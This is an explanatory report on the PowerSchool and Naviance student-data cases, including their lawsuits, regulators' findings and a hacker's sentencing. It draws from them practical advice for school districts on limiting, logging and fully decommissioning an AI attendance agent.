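The Texas Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Original Petition*, a 2025 lawsuit, accuses PowerSchool of deceiving schools, alleging that its data privacy agreements promised encryption, control of remote access, and regular auditing of logins, but that its practice fell well short. After hackers stole data, the company paid a ransom and told districts that the hackers had destroyed it. Dallas's schools repeated this to families. In May 2025, criminals began threatening schools in several states and Canada with what appeared to be the same data.

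The hacker, Matthew Lane, was a college student. In October 2025, a federal judge sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to pay about $14.1 million in restitution, for this and an earlier extortion scheme, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts (*Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions*).

The civil cases are still open. In March 2026 a federal judge in California allowed many of the claims that individuals and school districts had brought against PowerSchool and its owner, Bain Capital, to proceed (Bloomberg Law's *Bain Struggles to Dismiss PowerSchool User Data Breach Claims* (2026)). A week later, the judge ruled that the contractor, Movate, must also face negligence claims. The districts' lawyers describe their case as one for breach of contract (Kessler Topaz's *PowerSchool Holdings, Inc*), so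 it could help show how far districts can enforce a vendor's written promises.

PowerSchool also agreed to a separate $17.25 million settlement over its college-advising product, Naviance, and shared the cost with Chicago's school district. Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's *PowerSchool/Naviance court settlement* (2026) explains that the suit accused Naviance of sending student data to Google, Microsoft and a company called Heap through tracking technology. The alleged sharing didn't require a break-in, so a reviewer would have needed to check where the product was sending data to detect it.

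### What a district can take from the two breaches

Neither breach involved an AI agent, but both hackers got in with a valid login that had far too much access. An attendance agent also has a valid login, which it uses every day and which lets it change records. If someone stole the agent's key from the vendor, narrow permissions set by the district would still limit the damage.

The promises in both cases were also specific. Illuminate told New York schools that it logged operations that changed data, which a district would want an agent's vendor to do. The FTC alleges that the company's logging was inadequate. The invented district should ask to see a page of the real log before launch, and keep its own record in any case.

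Canadian regulators looked more closely at what the schools had done. OIPC Alberta's *Ontario and Alberta privacy commissioners release investigation findings into PowerSchool breach* (2025) found that some or all of the school bodies had left privacy terms out of their contracts, hadn't checked the company's safeguards, and hadn't limited support staff's remote access to the time needed to fix a problem. The commissioners also asked their governments to help schools negotiate with vendors and assess vendors' security. That is fair, because a single school board could hardly have inspected PowerSchool by itself. A board could much more easily have switched off remote access between repairs, and a district can also easily switch off an agent's access during the summer.

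### Harm that nobody records

It is unclear whether any case of an AI agent's action harming a school or its students has been documented yet. Either way, the public record would be a poor guide to such harm. The Illuminate and PowerSchool breaches produced extensive public records because breach laws made the companies notify people, and regulators then investigated. A wrong absence code usually isn't a breach, so it doesn't produce similar records.

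The people affected may not notice either. A student whose absence the agent wrongly excuses is unlikely to report it. If the agent worked through a teacher's login, the school may record a human error. A clerk who spots the mistake will probably just correct the attendance code without reporting it.

Public lists of AI failures don't fill this gap, because they rely largely on news stories. The AI Incident Database, for example, includes The Washington Post's article on the Chrome button, a feature that thousands of teachers could see on their own screens. Districts could learn more if they removed students' details from their complaint lists and shared the lists with other districts that use the same vendor.

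### Closing the agent down

When the contract ends, the district should first cut off the agent's access by disabling its account, canceling any scheduled tasks, revoking its tokens and removing its connectors from the student information system and the messaging service. Deleting the app from a list may not cancel a token it already holds, so someone should try the old connection to make sure it fails.

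The FTC's *Decision and Order* in the Illuminate case gives the company 30 days to end a former customer's access. The order binds only Illuminate, and 30 days may be reasonable for people who still need to download old reports. If an account can text families and edit records, the district should end its access the same day.

Next, before the vendor deletes anything, the district exports the logs, including every message and the old and new value of each code. The officer should open the files and look up a few known cases, since an export without student ID numbers would be almost useless.

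The vendor can then delete its copies. The deletion request should cover the agent's memory, which is whatever it keeps between conversations, such as a note that a mother prefers Spanish or that a family's excuses "sound doubtful". It should also cover stored prompts, anything held by the supplier of the AI model, and backups, which are what the hacker took from Illuminate. Illuminate's order requires the company to delete unneeded data within 90 days and to publish a retention schedule that covers former customers. The NDPA's limit is stricter, at 60 days from a written request. The district should also get a signed statement from the vendor listing what it deleted and when.

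A pilot that went no further needs the same treatment, as the Illinois district in the Illuminate case found out. The district should also keep the agent's phone number for at least another school year, with an automatic reply that gives the attendance office's number. Parents will have saved the agent's number as the school's, and if the vendor gives it up, the phone company may assign it to a stranger, who could then receive parents' texts about a child's illness.
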